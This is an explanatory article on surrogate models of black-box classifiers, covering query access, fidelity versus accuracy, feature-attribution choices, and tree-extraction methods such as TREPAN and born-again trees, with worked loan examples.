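# Local and global surrogate models of black-box classifiers, and what their generalisation guarantees mean

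## What a surrogate model is and why one is fitted

A surrogate model is a simple model that an analyst fits to the outputs of a complicated one, to get a readable model that behaves in roughly the same way. The complicated model here is a classifier, a function that takes a description of a case and returns one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a bank's classifier might take an applicant's income, debts and years in work and return "approve" or "decline". The description is the input, x, and its separate entries, such as income, are its features. Throughout, f stands for the classifier and g for the surrogate.

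Engineers usually produce f by giving a learning algorithm past cases with known outcomes. The algorithm searches a large family of functions for one that reproduces those outcomes well. That function may have millions of numerical parameters, none of which means much alone. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), defines a black box as any AI system whose workings are opaque or inaccessible to human understanding. *Task 3*, a chapter of guidance the ICO wrote with the Alan Turing Institute, gives the examples of neural networks, support vector machines and ensemble methods such as random forests, which pool the outputs of many decision trees.

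A classifier can be a black box because its owner keeps it secret, or because it is too complex to understand even when every parameter is public. In *The Explanation Game*, Watson and Floridi imagine an example of the second case. Bob explains to Alice why a neural network labelled a photograph "cat" by writing out the network's entire formula, which has some hundred layers of a million parameters each. The formula is correct, but Alice still cannot predict what the network would do with a slightly different photograph. A surrogate is meant to help in both cases, because fitting one needs nothing from f except its outputs.

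### Query access

An analyst has query access to f when they can choose an input and see the output. Vidal and Ferry (2026) call this black-box access in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*. They include surrogates among the explanations that an analyst can produce after training without inspecting the model's internals.

Experiments on patients or economies are slow and expensive, as Watson and Floridi point out, whereas a classifier returns an output for any well-formed input, usually at once and at almost no cost. The analyst can invent applicants, or submit one applicant twenty times with a different debt each time. Querying every possible input becomes impractical as the number of features grows, since twenty yes-or-no features already allow 1,048,576 different inputs and fifty allow about 10<sup>15</sup>.

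COMPAS, a proprietary tool that courts in several US states use to predict reoffending, shows how hard it is to study a model without being able to query it. Journalists at ProPublica could not query it and had to work backwards from a dataset of predictions it had already made. Later researchers used the same dataset and reached different conclusions about how far the tool relied on race. If they had been able to query it, they could at least have submitted the same record repeatedly with a single entry changed.

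Most fitted classifiers always return the same output for the same input, so one query per input is enough. Large language models are an exception. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper on financial regulation, describes how these models draw each next word at random from the likely candidates, so the same input can produce different outputs. Each query to such an f returns one draw from its conditional output distribution (the probabilities of its possible outputs given x), so the analyst may have to repeat the query. The same paper mentions models that update automatically as new data arrive. If f changes partway through the querying, the surrogate imitates a mixture of two classifiers.

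A query to f returns either a hard label, which is the class f predicts, or a soft label, which is the probability f assigns to a class, such as 0.64 for "approve". Soft labels carry more information, since probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 normally lead to the same hard label, but many deployed systems return only hard labels.

### The recipe

Surrogate methods differ a good deal in their details, but nearly all of them share four steps.

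1. Choose inputs. The analyst draws them from a query distribution Q, which might be the bank's past applications or might be entirely synthetic.
2. Submit each input to f and record the output. The true outcomes, such as whether an applicant later repaid, play no part.
3. Choose a surrogate class G, meaning a set of models simple enough to read, and find the g in G whose outputs best match the recorded ones.
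4. Draw fresh inputs from an evaluation distribution μ, submit them to f as well, and measure how often or how closely g agrees.

The "simple enough" condition in step 3 is strict. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite work suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules or nodes. The smallest non-trivial decision tree has a single split. It compares one feature with one threshold and returns one class on each side. The table shows such a tree applied to eight invented loan applicants. The analyst fits the tree on applicants 1 to 5 and keeps 6 to 8 as the fresh inputs. The classifier f returns "approve" when its soft label for approval is at least 0.5.

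| Applicant | Income (£000) | Debt (£000) | Soft label of f for "approve" | Hard label of f | Hard label of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 4 | 0.09 | decline | decline |
| 2 | 24 | 1 | 0.27 | decline | decline |
| 3 | 32 | 6 | 0.64 | approve | approve |
| 4 | 41 | 3 | 0.88 | approve | approve |
| 5 | 52 | 38 | 0.31 | decline | approve |
| 6 (fresh) | 21 | 2 | 0.16 | decline | decline |
| 7 (fresh) | 30 | 12 | 0.42 | decline | approve |
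| 8 (fresh) | 67 | 9 | 0.95 | approve | approve |

The five applicants have four gaps between neighbouring incomes and four between neighbouring debts, so there are eight places to split. Splitting between incomes of £24,000 and £32,000 disagrees with f on one applicant, while each of the other seven splits disagrees on two. Putting the threshold halfway gives a surrogate that declines applicants with incomes below £28,000 and approves the rest. It disagrees with f on one of the five applicants used for fitting (applicant 5, who has a good income but very large debt) and on one of the three fresh ones (applicant 7).

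The halfway point was only a convention. A threshold of £31,000 fits the first five rows equally well and would have got applicant 7 right. Since the analyst can query f, they can invent a few applicants with incomes between £24,000 and £32,000 and see where f switches.

### Loss, risk and overfitting

Counting disagreements is one way of scoring a surrogate. In general the analyst picks a loss function L, which assigns a penalty to each pair of outputs. The zero-one loss is 1 when the two hard labels differ and 0 when they match. For soft labels a common choice is the squared difference. The expected loss over the evaluation distribution is the risk of g:

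$$R_\mu(g) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\big[L(g(x), f(x))\big]$$

Under the zero-one loss this is simply the probability that g and f disagree on an input drawn from μ. Nobody can compute it exactly without querying f everywhere, so the analyst estimates it by the empirical risk, the average loss over m sampled inputs:

$$\hat{R}(g) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(g(x_i), f(x_i))$$

The empirical risk is 1/5 on the fitting rows of the table and 1/3 on the fresh rows, though three fresh rows are far too few to make the second figure reliable. Ordinary supervised learning uses the same formulas with the true outcome y in place of f(x), and takes the expectation over the data distribution P, from which real cases and outcomes are drawn. Because a surrogate's risk compares g(x) with f(x), a low risk means that g is close to f but doesn't show whether f predicts the true outcomes correctly.

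The choice of loss matters because a surrogate can reproduce a classifier's decisions well and its probabilities poorly, or the reverse. If the analyst fits the one-split tree to the soft labels with squared loss, the best split is again at £28,000, and g now returns the average soft label on each side, 0.18 below and 0.61 above. The mean squared loss is 0.036 on the fitting rows and about 0.051 on the fresh ones. Applicant 8 contributes the most to the fresh loss, even though the two hard labels agree, because g returns 0.61 and the soft label is 0.95. Applicant 7, the only fresh case where the hard labels disagree, contributes less than a third as much.

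Step 4 uses fresh inputs because a model can overfit, meaning that it does well on the data used to fit it and badly on new data. Adding a second split to the tree is enough to cause this here. If the tree also declines everyone with an income above £46,500, it matches f on all five fitting rows. But it then declines applicant 8, who has the highest income in the table and whom f approves with near certainty, so it now disagrees with f on two of the three fresh rows. If the second split were instead on debt, at £22,000, the tree would still match all five fitting rows but disagree with f on only one fresh row, so the fitting rows give no basis for choosing between the two trees.

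### Global and local surrogates

The tree in the example is a global surrogate, since the analyst means it to imitate f for all applicants. A local surrogate is meant to imitate f only near one chosen input. Both follow the recipe and differ mainly in where the inputs in steps 1 and 4 lie.

Applicant 5 shows why a local surrogate can be useful. The applicant has an income of £52,000 and was declined by f, but the global tree returns "approve", so it can't explain the refusal, which is what the applicant is likely to ask about. An analyst could query f on invented neighbours, such as people with about the same income and debts between £10,000 and £50,000, and fit a simple model to those outputs alone. The result might be a rule about debt that holds for people like applicant 5 but fails badly for people earning £20,000.

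According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, global explanations matter more to developers, validators and regulators, while a customer whom a bank has turned down wants a local one. According to the ICO's *Annexe 3*, a catalogue of supplementary explanation tools, surrogates can generally provide either kind.

### Who fits surrogates, and for what

An organisation that wants a readable model could use one from the start, and the ICO advises preferring this when the data describe people's social or demographic characteristics. People fit a surrogate when somebody has already chosen f for its performance, or when the person who wants to understand f did not build it. The second case is common. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which half of the respondents had only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they used,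 because third parties had supplied the models.

Watson and Floridi sort the reasons for explaining a classifier into auditing, validation and discovery. An auditor wants to know whether f treats people differently by race or sex, either directly or through a stand-in such as postcode. If a small tree that imitates a lending model splits first on postcode, the auditor knows which queries to make next, although the split does not prove discrimination.

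One reason to fit a surrogate is validation, which is mostly debugging. Watson and Floridi give the example of an image classifier for farm animals that scored 100% on its training images but mislabelled every horse in a test set. It had learned to detect a small watermark that appeared on all the horse photographs in the training data and none of the others. They present this as overfitting, but unlike in the loan example, fresh data would not have revealed the problem if the test photographs had also carried the watermark. A local surrogate might have revealed it even then, because a surrogate fitted around a single horse picture, with patches of the image as its features, would probably put most of its weight on the patch with the watermark. A person looking at the surrogate would see the problem without a test set.

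In scientific discovery, researchers fit a surrogate to learn about the subject f models rather than about f itself. Suppose f predicts the subtype of a poorly understood disease very accurately from molecular data. It has presumably picked up some regularity that researchers have missed, and a readable surrogate may suggest what to look for. This use requires the extra assumption that f performs well because it has learned something true about the disease, and the resulting hypotheses still need testing on patients.

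The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, treats an unexplainable system as a risk in its own right. Its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) lists, as one possible measure, considering techniques such as LIME, a widely used method that fits a simple local model to f's outputs on altered copies of one input. In the EDPS's example, a neural network diagnoses pneumonia and LIME produces a heatmap over the X-ray, which the EDPS says helps radiologists understand the network's reasoning. That description is generous, because the heatmap displays the weights of g, the local model, and informs the radiologist about f only as far as g matches f around that particular X-ray. Institutions need only consider such techniques, and the EDPS adds that nobody should rely on the document as a set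 of compliance guidelines.

### Compressing and copying a model

Fitting one model to another's outputs is also the standard way to do two things unrelated to explanation. The first is compression, where a company with a large, slow model trains a smaller one on its outputs so that the smaller one can run on a phone or handle more requests per second. Vidal and Ferry treat compression as a separate task from generating explanations. The smaller model must take little compute to run, but people don't need to be able to read it, so a network with a million parameters may be an excellent compression of one with a billion.

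The second reason to fit a surrogate is copying. Someone with query access to a commercial model can record its outputs and train a substitute on them, perhaps to avoid paying for the original or to search the substitute for weaknesses that the original may share. The copier usually works without the owner's consent, and the owner may respond by limiting the number of queries or returning only hard labels. Both restrictions also hinder outside auditors, whose queries look much like a copier's.

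The practical difference is how far the surrogate class G can be enlarged. People who compress or copy a model can enlarge it until g matches f as closely as they need, within their limits on computing or queries. Someone who wants an explanation has to stop while g is still readable, so g will often disagree with f however many more queries are made.

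## Agreement with the model versus accuracy about the world

Engineers fit f to true outcomes, and an analyst fits g to the outputs of f. The formulas are the same in both cases, so readers can easily mistake a result about g's agreement with f for a result about applicants.

### Two joint distributions

Supervised learning starts from pairs (x, y) of inputs and true outcomes. Analysts usually assume that these pairs are independent draws from one fixed but unknown joint distribution P(X, Y), which gives the probability of each combination of input and outcome. An analyst fitting a surrogate instead works with pairs (x, ŷ), where ŷ is the output of f. Watson and Floridi therefore treat the joint distribution of X and Ŷ, rather than that of X and Y, as the thing to explain.

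The philosopher Michael Strevens distinguishes understanding why something happens from understanding *with* a theory, which means being able to use the theory to predict and explain. A physicist who applies Newtonian mechanics to billiard balls understands with the theory, even though the theory is strictly false. In the same way, somebody could learn to predict every decision of a lending model that is badly wrong about borrowers.

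Any joint distribution splits into a distribution over inputs and a distribution over outputs given the input. For real cases and for the surrogate's fitting data, the two factorisations are:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) \qquad\qquad Q(x, \hat{y}) = Q(x)\,p_f(\hat{y} \mid x)$$

The world fixes both factors on the left. On the right, the analyst chooses Q(x), and f determines its own conditional output distribution, p<sub>f</sub>(ŷ | x). Each query gives information about p<sub>f</sub> at one input. If Q is the distribution of real inputs, the result is Watson and Floridi's joint distribution of X and Ŷ, but the analyst can choose a different Q.

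This gives the analyst data that the bank lacks. The bank never learns whether the applicants it declined would have repaid, so it has no repayment record for applicant 5, whereas f returns a label for applicant 5 and for any invented neighbour. However, the analyst cannot learn anything about P(y | x) from these labels, no matter how many they collect. And because Q is a choice, the claim that g matches f has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the inputs on which it should hold.

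### Complete, precise and forthcoming

Watson and Floridi argue that a fitted model is much easier to study than the world because it is normally complete (nothing outside x influences its output), precise (the same input always gives the same output), and forthcoming (it returns an output for any well-formed input). An analyst can therefore change one feature, hold the rest fixed, and know that the feature caused any change in the output.

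Completeness is little help when the question concerns a variable that f does not take as input. Suppose a lending model uses postcode but not race. No query can vary race to show its effect, even if postcode closely tracks race. The analyst has to add a second model, fitted to outside data, that predicts race from postcode, and any errors in it carry through to the explanation. Watson and Floridi point out that adding such a model brings back the ordinary difficulties of studying society, where causes go unobserved, measurements are noisy and nobody can query the system at will.

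Precision fails for models that compute their outputs by random sampling. Watson and Floridi's example is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of statistical methods that estimate a quantity from many random draws. They regard this as a mild exception, because the estimate converges as the number of draws grows, and standard inequalities bound the remaining error. A large language model is a harder case, because each query returns a single sampled reply rather than an average of many.

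Most of these models have had a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly they choose each token (a word or piece of a word). Identical prompts often get different replies even at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most probable token. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab that produced 80 different replies in 1,000 runs at temperature 0.

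The cause, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, is a combination of rounding and server load. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change a sum. Adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, but cancelling the two large numbers first gives 0.1. A server handles several users' requests in one batch, and the batch size affects the order of the additions, so a reply can depend on how busy the server is. Server load is not part of x, so completeness fails here as well from the user's point of view. When the engineers used code that keeps the order the same for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

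An outside analyst can't install that code on somebody else's server, and may not be able to set the temperature either. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* warns that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting. The problem is probably smaller for a classifier that answers in one word than for a long reply, where an early difference affects everything after it. Soft labels don't remove the problem, because token probabilities also vary across hardware, batch sizes and runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Soft labels are therefore unreliable around 0.5, where a small change can also flip the hard label.

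A model's owner may restrict access to it, as happened with COMPAS, and may also keep the list of features secret. A language model used as a classifier can also refuse to answer or give a reply that is neither "approve" nor "decline". The analyst then has to decide how to count those replies, and the surrogate will reflect both that decision and the model's behaviour.

### Label noise

Two applicants with identical records can have different outcomes, for example if one of them loses a job the following month. If 20% of the people with a certain record default, no rule based on the record alone can be wrong about fewer than 20% of them. This variation is called label noise, and it sets a minimum error for every model, including f.

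A deterministic f has no such floor. Its conditional output distribution puts all the probability on one label, so a surrogate identical to f would have a risk of exactly zero. Any disagreement must then come from the surrogate class G or from the finite sample of queries:

$$R_\mu(g) = \underbrace{\min_{g' \in G} R_\mu(g')}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R_\mu(g) - \min_{g' \in G} R_\mu(g')}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

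Apparent label noise returns when g uses fewer features than f. Among applicants who earn £30,000, f may approve those with small debts and decline those with large ones. A tree that splits only on income gives them all the same prediction, and their labels seem to vary at random. More queries will not remove this disagreement, but letting the tree split on debt might. In the formula, it is part of the approximation error.

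The noise is real when the analyst receives labels drawn from f's probabilities. Let f(x) be the probability of "approve", let g(x) be the surrogate's estimate of it, and let Ŷ be 1 for "approve" and 0 for "decline". The Brier loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the label, (g(x) − Ŷ)². Since Ŷ is 1 with probability f(x), the expected loss at x is as follows, leaving out the argument x for brevity:

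$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}\big[(g-\hat{Y})^2\big] &= f(1-g)^2 + (1-f)g^2 \\ &= g^2 - 2fg + f \\ &= (g-f)^2 + f(1-f)\end{aligned}$$

The term f(1 − f) is the variance of the drawn label and does not depend on g. It is also the expected loss from predicting f itself. The remainder, (g − f)², is the extra expected loss from predicting g instead of f, which statisticians call regret. Burger (2026) uses this decomposition in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* to interpret squared disagreement as a measure of fidelity when the surrogate returns probabilities.

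For applicant 7, f gave a probability of 0.42 and the one-split tree gave 0.61. The tree's expected Brier loss against a sampled label is about 0.280, of which 0.244 is noise and 0.036 is regret. A perfect copy of f would still score 0.244, so a raw score against sampled labels makes a good surrogate look poor. Two surrogates tested on the same inputs are still ranked correctly on average, because the noise term is the same for both. If the analyst averages k independently sampled labels for each query, the noise term falls to f(1 − f)/k.

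Burger stresses that f is used here as the reference forecast, not as verified truth. Suppose that f's probability is meant to be the chance of repayment, and that 61% of people like applicant 7 do repay. Then g is exactly right and f is too pessimistic, but g still has regret because regret is measured against f.

### What agreement implies about accuracy

Agreement with f does put limits on a surrogate's accuracy, provided that somebody knows how accurate f is. Let err(f) and err(g) be the probabilities that the hard labels of f and g differ from the true outcome, and let dis(g, f) be the probability that they differ from each other. If all three refer to the same distribution of cases, then:

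$$|\,\mathrm{err}(f) - \mathrm{dis}(g,f)\,| \;\le\; \mathrm{err}(g) \;\le\; \mathrm{err}(f) + \mathrm{dis}(g,f)$$

The proof needs only the fact that if two labels differ, a third label cannot equal both of them.

- Whenever g is wrong, either f is wrong too or g differs from f. So err(g) ≤ err(f) + dis(g, f), which is the upper limit.
- Whenever f is wrong, either g is wrong too or g differs from f. So err(f) ≤ err(g) + dis(g, f), which rearranges to err(g) ≥ err(f) − dis(g, f).
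- Whenever g differs from f, at least one of them is wrong. So dis(g, f) ≤ err(g) + err(f), which rearranges to err(g) ≥ dis(g, f) − err(f).

The last two inequalities together give the lower limit.

Suppose f is wrong about 10% of applicants and its surrogate g disagrees with f on 5%. The surrogate's error rate must then lie between 5% and 15%. With two classes, g corrects f's error in some disagreements and makes a new error in the rest, so its exact error rate depends on how many of the disagreements fall on cases that f got wrong. The table gives the figures for 1,000 applicants, with 100 errors by f and 50 disagreements.

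| Disagreements where f is wrong | Disagreements where f is right | Errors by g | Error rate of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 5% |
| 25 | 25 | 100 | 10% |
| 5 | 45 | 140 | 14% |
| 0 | 50 | 150 | 15% |

The 14% row is the expected result if the disagreements are unrelated to f's mistakes, since f is wrong about 10% of applicants and so about 5 of the 50 on whom the models disagree. To find out which row applies, the analyst needs the true outcomes of only those 50 applicants, because g is right about the others exactly when f is.

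The limits also show why a close copy of an inaccurate classifier is inaccurate. If f is wrong 40% of the time and g disagrees with it on 5% of cases, g is wrong at least 35% of the time. Burger notes that a surrogate can faithfully reproduce a classifier's errors and the spurious patterns it relies on.

The bound requires err(f) and the disagreement between f and g to be measured on the same distribution, and this condition is easy to break. A bank usually measures err(f) on real applicants, while an analyst may measure disagreement on synthetic ones. Suppose err(f) is 10% on real applicants, and the surrogate g disagrees with f on 5% of the synthetic applicants but 30% of the real ones. The surrogate's error rate on real applicants then lies between 20% and 40%, and the 5% figure cannot be used to bound it.

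### Ambiguous fidelity

People who ask for a faithful explanation may want it to be faithful to the classifier f, or to what f makes predictions about, such as borrowers, patients or cells. The two explanations can differ even when f predicts well.

In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model, trained on hospital records, that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for other pneumonia patients. The records did show this pattern, because doctors sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra attention lowered their death rate. "Asthma lowers the predicted risk" correctly explains the model but is wrong about how asthma affects someone with pneumonia, and patients could die if a hospital used it to decide whom to send home. A surrogate that agreed perfectly with the model would reproduce the pattern without revealing its cause.

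The title of *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) names a closely related choice. The paper applies it to a dispute about feature attribution, the practice of dividing a single prediction among the input features.

### Breaking or keeping dependence between features

Most attribution methods need to know what f would return if some of the features were missing. Since f accepts only complete inputs, the analyst has to fill the gaps and average the results. Write S for the set of features that keep their values from x, and S̄ for the rest. The two usual averages are:

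$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] \qquad\qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Suppose the analyst keeps applicant 5's debt of £38,000 and drops the income. The marginal average combines that debt with the incomes of all applicants, including people earning £18,000, to whom nobody would have lent that much. The conditional average uses only the incomes of people who owe about £38,000. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that the two agree in general only when the features are independent. The Shapley value, a widely used attribution, adds features one at a time and averages the resulting changes in v over every possible order, so it depends on which average the analyst chose.

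*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues for breaking the dependence between features. In its example, two features are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability, and f returns x₁. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is ½, which leaves ½ to divide between the features. Marginal averages give all of it to x₁. Conditional averages give ¼ to each feature, because knowing x₂ reveals x₁, even though f never uses x₂. The paper's general argument is that a program's inputs cause its output, however the features affect each other outside the computer. To find the effect of one input, you therefore set it by hand and leave the others as they would have been, which is what the marginal average does. The popular tool SHAP defined its values with conditional averages and used marginal ones as an approximation,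 but the paper argues that the marginal averages are the right quantity.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, object to the inputs created by methods that shuffle one feature's values between cases and record how much the predictions worsen. If a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men, and these predictions are guesses because the training data contains no such cases. In one simulation, ten features had known effects on the outcome, and two of them were strongly correlated. For random forests and neural networks, shuffling ranked the correlated pair above three other features with the same true effect, and often above one with a larger effect. The ranking was correct when all the features were independent, and for linear regression even with the correlation.

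*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) extends the criticism to SHAP and proposes shuffles that keep new points close to the real data. One of these shuffles provably preserves the distribution of the features, but only if their dependence has the form of a Gaussian copula.

Another of Hooker and Mentch's simulations suggests that the two camps disagree less than they seem to. The outcome depended only on x₁, which was strongly correlated with x₂. A random forest trained on this data gave outputs that did not vary with x₂ where there were data points, but did in the corners without data. A shuffling method that finds some reliance on x₂ is therefore right about the forest as a mathematical function, but misleading about the outcome and about how the forest treats cases that actually occur.

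To keep the dependence between features, the analyst has to estimate how they vary together. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) points out that methods that do this inherit the errors in that estimate. The results may also be harder to follow. In a study reported in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a variant that treats every missing feature as independent, although it produces the most unrealistic inputs.

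Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose, and they test this on two datasets. On the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on LendingClub loans. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set them to their averages one at a time, in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with marginal values than with conditional ones. This was close to inevitable, because in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is how much the score changes when the feature moves to the average. The result still confirms that a declined applicant who wants a different answer from this model should ask for marginal values.

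The second dataset held gene measurements from leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, fitted a sparse linear model, and checked which ranking found more of the 40. Here the conditional values did better. A sparse model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, and conditional values give the dropped genes some credit. Marginal values also improved when they switched to a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, so part of the difference came from the choice of f. Neither kind of value shows that a gene causes the response. Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions become causal claims about the world only under assumptions that people rarely state and that hold even less often.

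Anyone who fits a surrogate must make the same choice about Q. In Janzing and colleagues' example, if an analyst queries only realistic inputs, the surrogate g(x) = x₂ always agrees with f, even though f ignores x₂. A query with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 would reveal the difference, but that input never occurs.

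## How a global surrogate is fitted

The quickest way to fit a global surrogate is to take the available inputs, replace their true outcomes with f's labels, and run an ordinary learning algorithm. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents an explanation tool, does this in a few lines of Python. It trains a neural network, records the network's predictions on the training inputs, and fits a decision tree of depth three to those predictions. Decision trees are popular surrogates because a person can read one from top to bottom and a large enough tree can approximate almost any classifier.

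Standard tree-learning algorithms such as CART and C4.5 are greedy. They start with all the inputs in one node, try every feature and threshold, keep the split that best separates the classes, and repeat this within each resulting node without revisiting earlier splits. If 400 inputs divide evenly at each split, a node four levels down holds only 25, and with hundreds of features to choose from, some split will probably separate their labels well by chance. An analyst fitting a surrogate can avoid this by querying f on more inputs at each node.

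### TREPAN and born-again trees

In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* used an algorithm called TREPAN to fit a decision tree to a neural network's predictions. At each new node, TREPAN generates random inputs that satisfy every condition on the path to that node, such as "income above £28,000". It draws each feature from that feature's own distribution in the training data, so an input can combine values that would not normally occur together. The neural network then labels these inputs. In the experiments, TREPAN used at least 1,000 inputs to choose each split, however deep the node was.

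TREPAN also grows the tree in an unusual order. It always expands the node with the largest value of

$$\text{reach} \times (1 - \text{fidelity})$$

where reach is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. The product is the share of all inputs that reach the node and get the wrong label there. If the analyst limits the size of the tree, the limited number of splits therefore goes where there is most disagreement to remove. A split can also test several conditions at once, for example whether an applicant meets at least two out of three. Such splits keep the tree small, but each one takes longer to read.

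On four datasets, the trees that TREPAN extracted agreed with their networks on 86% to 96% of test cases. They were also more accurate than the trees that C4.5 grew from the true outcomes. On heart disease, the network was right 84.5% of the time, the TREPAN tree 81.8% and the C4.5 tree 71.0%. For recognising protein-coding DNA, the TREPAN tree had 10 internal nodes and the C4.5 tree had 155.

The weakest agreement was on a dataset of DNA promoters, where the tree matched the network on 85.7% of cases. The tree classified 87.6% of cases correctly and the network 90.6%. Because there are only two classes, exactly one of the two models is right whenever they disagree, so the tree was right in about two out of five disagreements.

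Breiman and Shang proposed a related method in 1996 and called the results born-again trees. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) quotes their goal, which was to take a probability distribution over the inputs and "find the tree that best represents f(x)". Their f was an ensemble of trees. They used it to label a new dataset and grew a single tree on that dataset. To get inputs for a deep node, their method uses rejection sampling. It draws from the whole distribution and discards every input that does not reach the node. If one input in 1,000 reaches the node, collecting 1,000 usable inputs takes about a million draws.

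### Sampling inside a node

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) avoids this waste by choosing a query distribution Q that allows direct sampling inside any node. Its algorithm has five steps.

1. Fit Q to the training inputs as a mixture of axis-aligned Gaussians. Each Gaussian is a bell-shaped cloud of inputs with its own mean and spread for every feature.
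2. Start with a tree that has a single leaf, labelled with the class that f returns most often under Q.
3. For each leaf, draw n inputs from the part of Q that reaches it, and label them with f.
4. Use these labels to estimate how much each possible split would gain.
5. Split the leaf with the largest gain, give each new leaf its majority label, and go back to step 3. Stop when the tree reaches a chosen size or no split gains anything.

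"Axis-aligned" means the features are independent within each cloud. They can still be related across the mixture, because one cloud may have both higher incomes and higher debts than another.

Step 3 relies on this independence. The splits above a node confine each feature j to an interval from s<sub>j</sub> to t<sub>j</sub>, which may be unbounded on either side, so the inputs that reach the node fill a box. Let cloud k have weight a<sub>k</sub> in the mixture, and let its mean and standard deviation for feature j be m<sub>kj</sub> and σ<sub>kj</sub>. The share of Q that comes from cloud k and lies inside the box is

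$$a_k \prod_{j} \left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{t_j - m_{kj}}{\sigma_{kj}}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_j - m_{kj}}{\sigma_{kj}}\right)\right]$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The algorithm picks a cloud with probability proportional to this number, then draws each feature from the part of its bell curve inside the box. Every draw reaches the node.

Suppose, for the loan classifier, that Q consists of two clouds of equal weight. The first has a mean income of £22,000 and a standard deviation of £8,000, and the second has a mean of £52,000 and a standard deviation of £12,000. The tree has already split at £28,000. About 23% of the first cloud and 98% of the second lie above this threshold, so the right-hand node holds about 60% of Q. To sample within that node, the algorithm picks the second cloud about 81% of the time.

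### One split with numbers

The gain in step 4 uses Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed the labels in a group are. For a group of inputs C it is

$$H(C) = \Pr_Q[C]\,\Big(1 - \sum_{y} \Pr_Q[f(x) = y \mid C]^2\Big)$$

The expression in brackets is the probability that two inputs drawn at random from C get different labels from f. It is 0 when f gives every input in C the same label and, with two classes, 0.5 when the labels are evenly split. The factor in front weights the group by its share of Q. The gain of a split is H for the node minus the sum of H for the two sides.

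Suppose the algorithm draws 1,000 applicants with incomes above £28,000, and f approves 700 of them. The table compares two possible splits of this node.

| Group | Share of Q | Approved by f | Unweighted impurity | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole node | 0.60 | 70% | 0.420 | 0.252 |
| Debt up to £20,000 | 0.45 | 88% | 0.211 | 0.095 |
| Debt above £20,000 | 0.15 | 16% | 0.269 | 0.040 |
| Income up to £49,000 | 0.30 | 62% | 0.471 | 0.141 |
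| Income above £49,000 | 0.30 | 78% | 0.343 | 0.103 |

Splitting the right-hand node on debt gains 0.252 − 0.095 − 0.040 = 0.117, while splitting it on income gains only 0.008. The other leaf, for incomes up to £28,000, holds 40% of Q. If f declines 95% of the applicants there, its H is 0.038, so no split of it can gain more than that. The algorithm therefore splits the right-hand node on debt.

Before the split, the tree approved everyone in this node and disagreed with f on 30% of them. Afterwards it approves those with small debts, declines the rest, and disagrees with f on 13%. Across both leaves of the original tree, fidelity under Q rises from 80% to about 90%. The income split has a positive Gini gain but would have left fidelity unchanged, because f approves a majority on both sides. Gini gain rewards purer groups because they may be easier to split later, so the split with the highest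 gain is not always the one that raises fidelity most.

As n grows, the estimated tree converges to the tree that the same greedy procedure would grow with unlimited queries, which may not be the best tree of its size.

### How well the extracted trees agreed

Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with CART trees and with born-again trees. On a random forest that predicts diabetes risk from 384 features, and on a controller for a simulated cart that balances a pole, their trees had the highest fidelity at every tree size they tried. They then compared their algorithm with only CART on further problems. The table gives the F<sub>1</sub> scores for the classification problems, treating f's labels as correct. An F<sub>1</sub> score combines precision and recall, and equals 1 for perfect agreement.

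| Dataset | Cases | f | Fidelity, active sampling | Fidelity, CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | forest | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | neural net | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | 366 | forest | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Dermatology | 366 | neural net | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | 97 | forest | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Prostate cancer | 97 | neural net | 0.842 | 0.820 |

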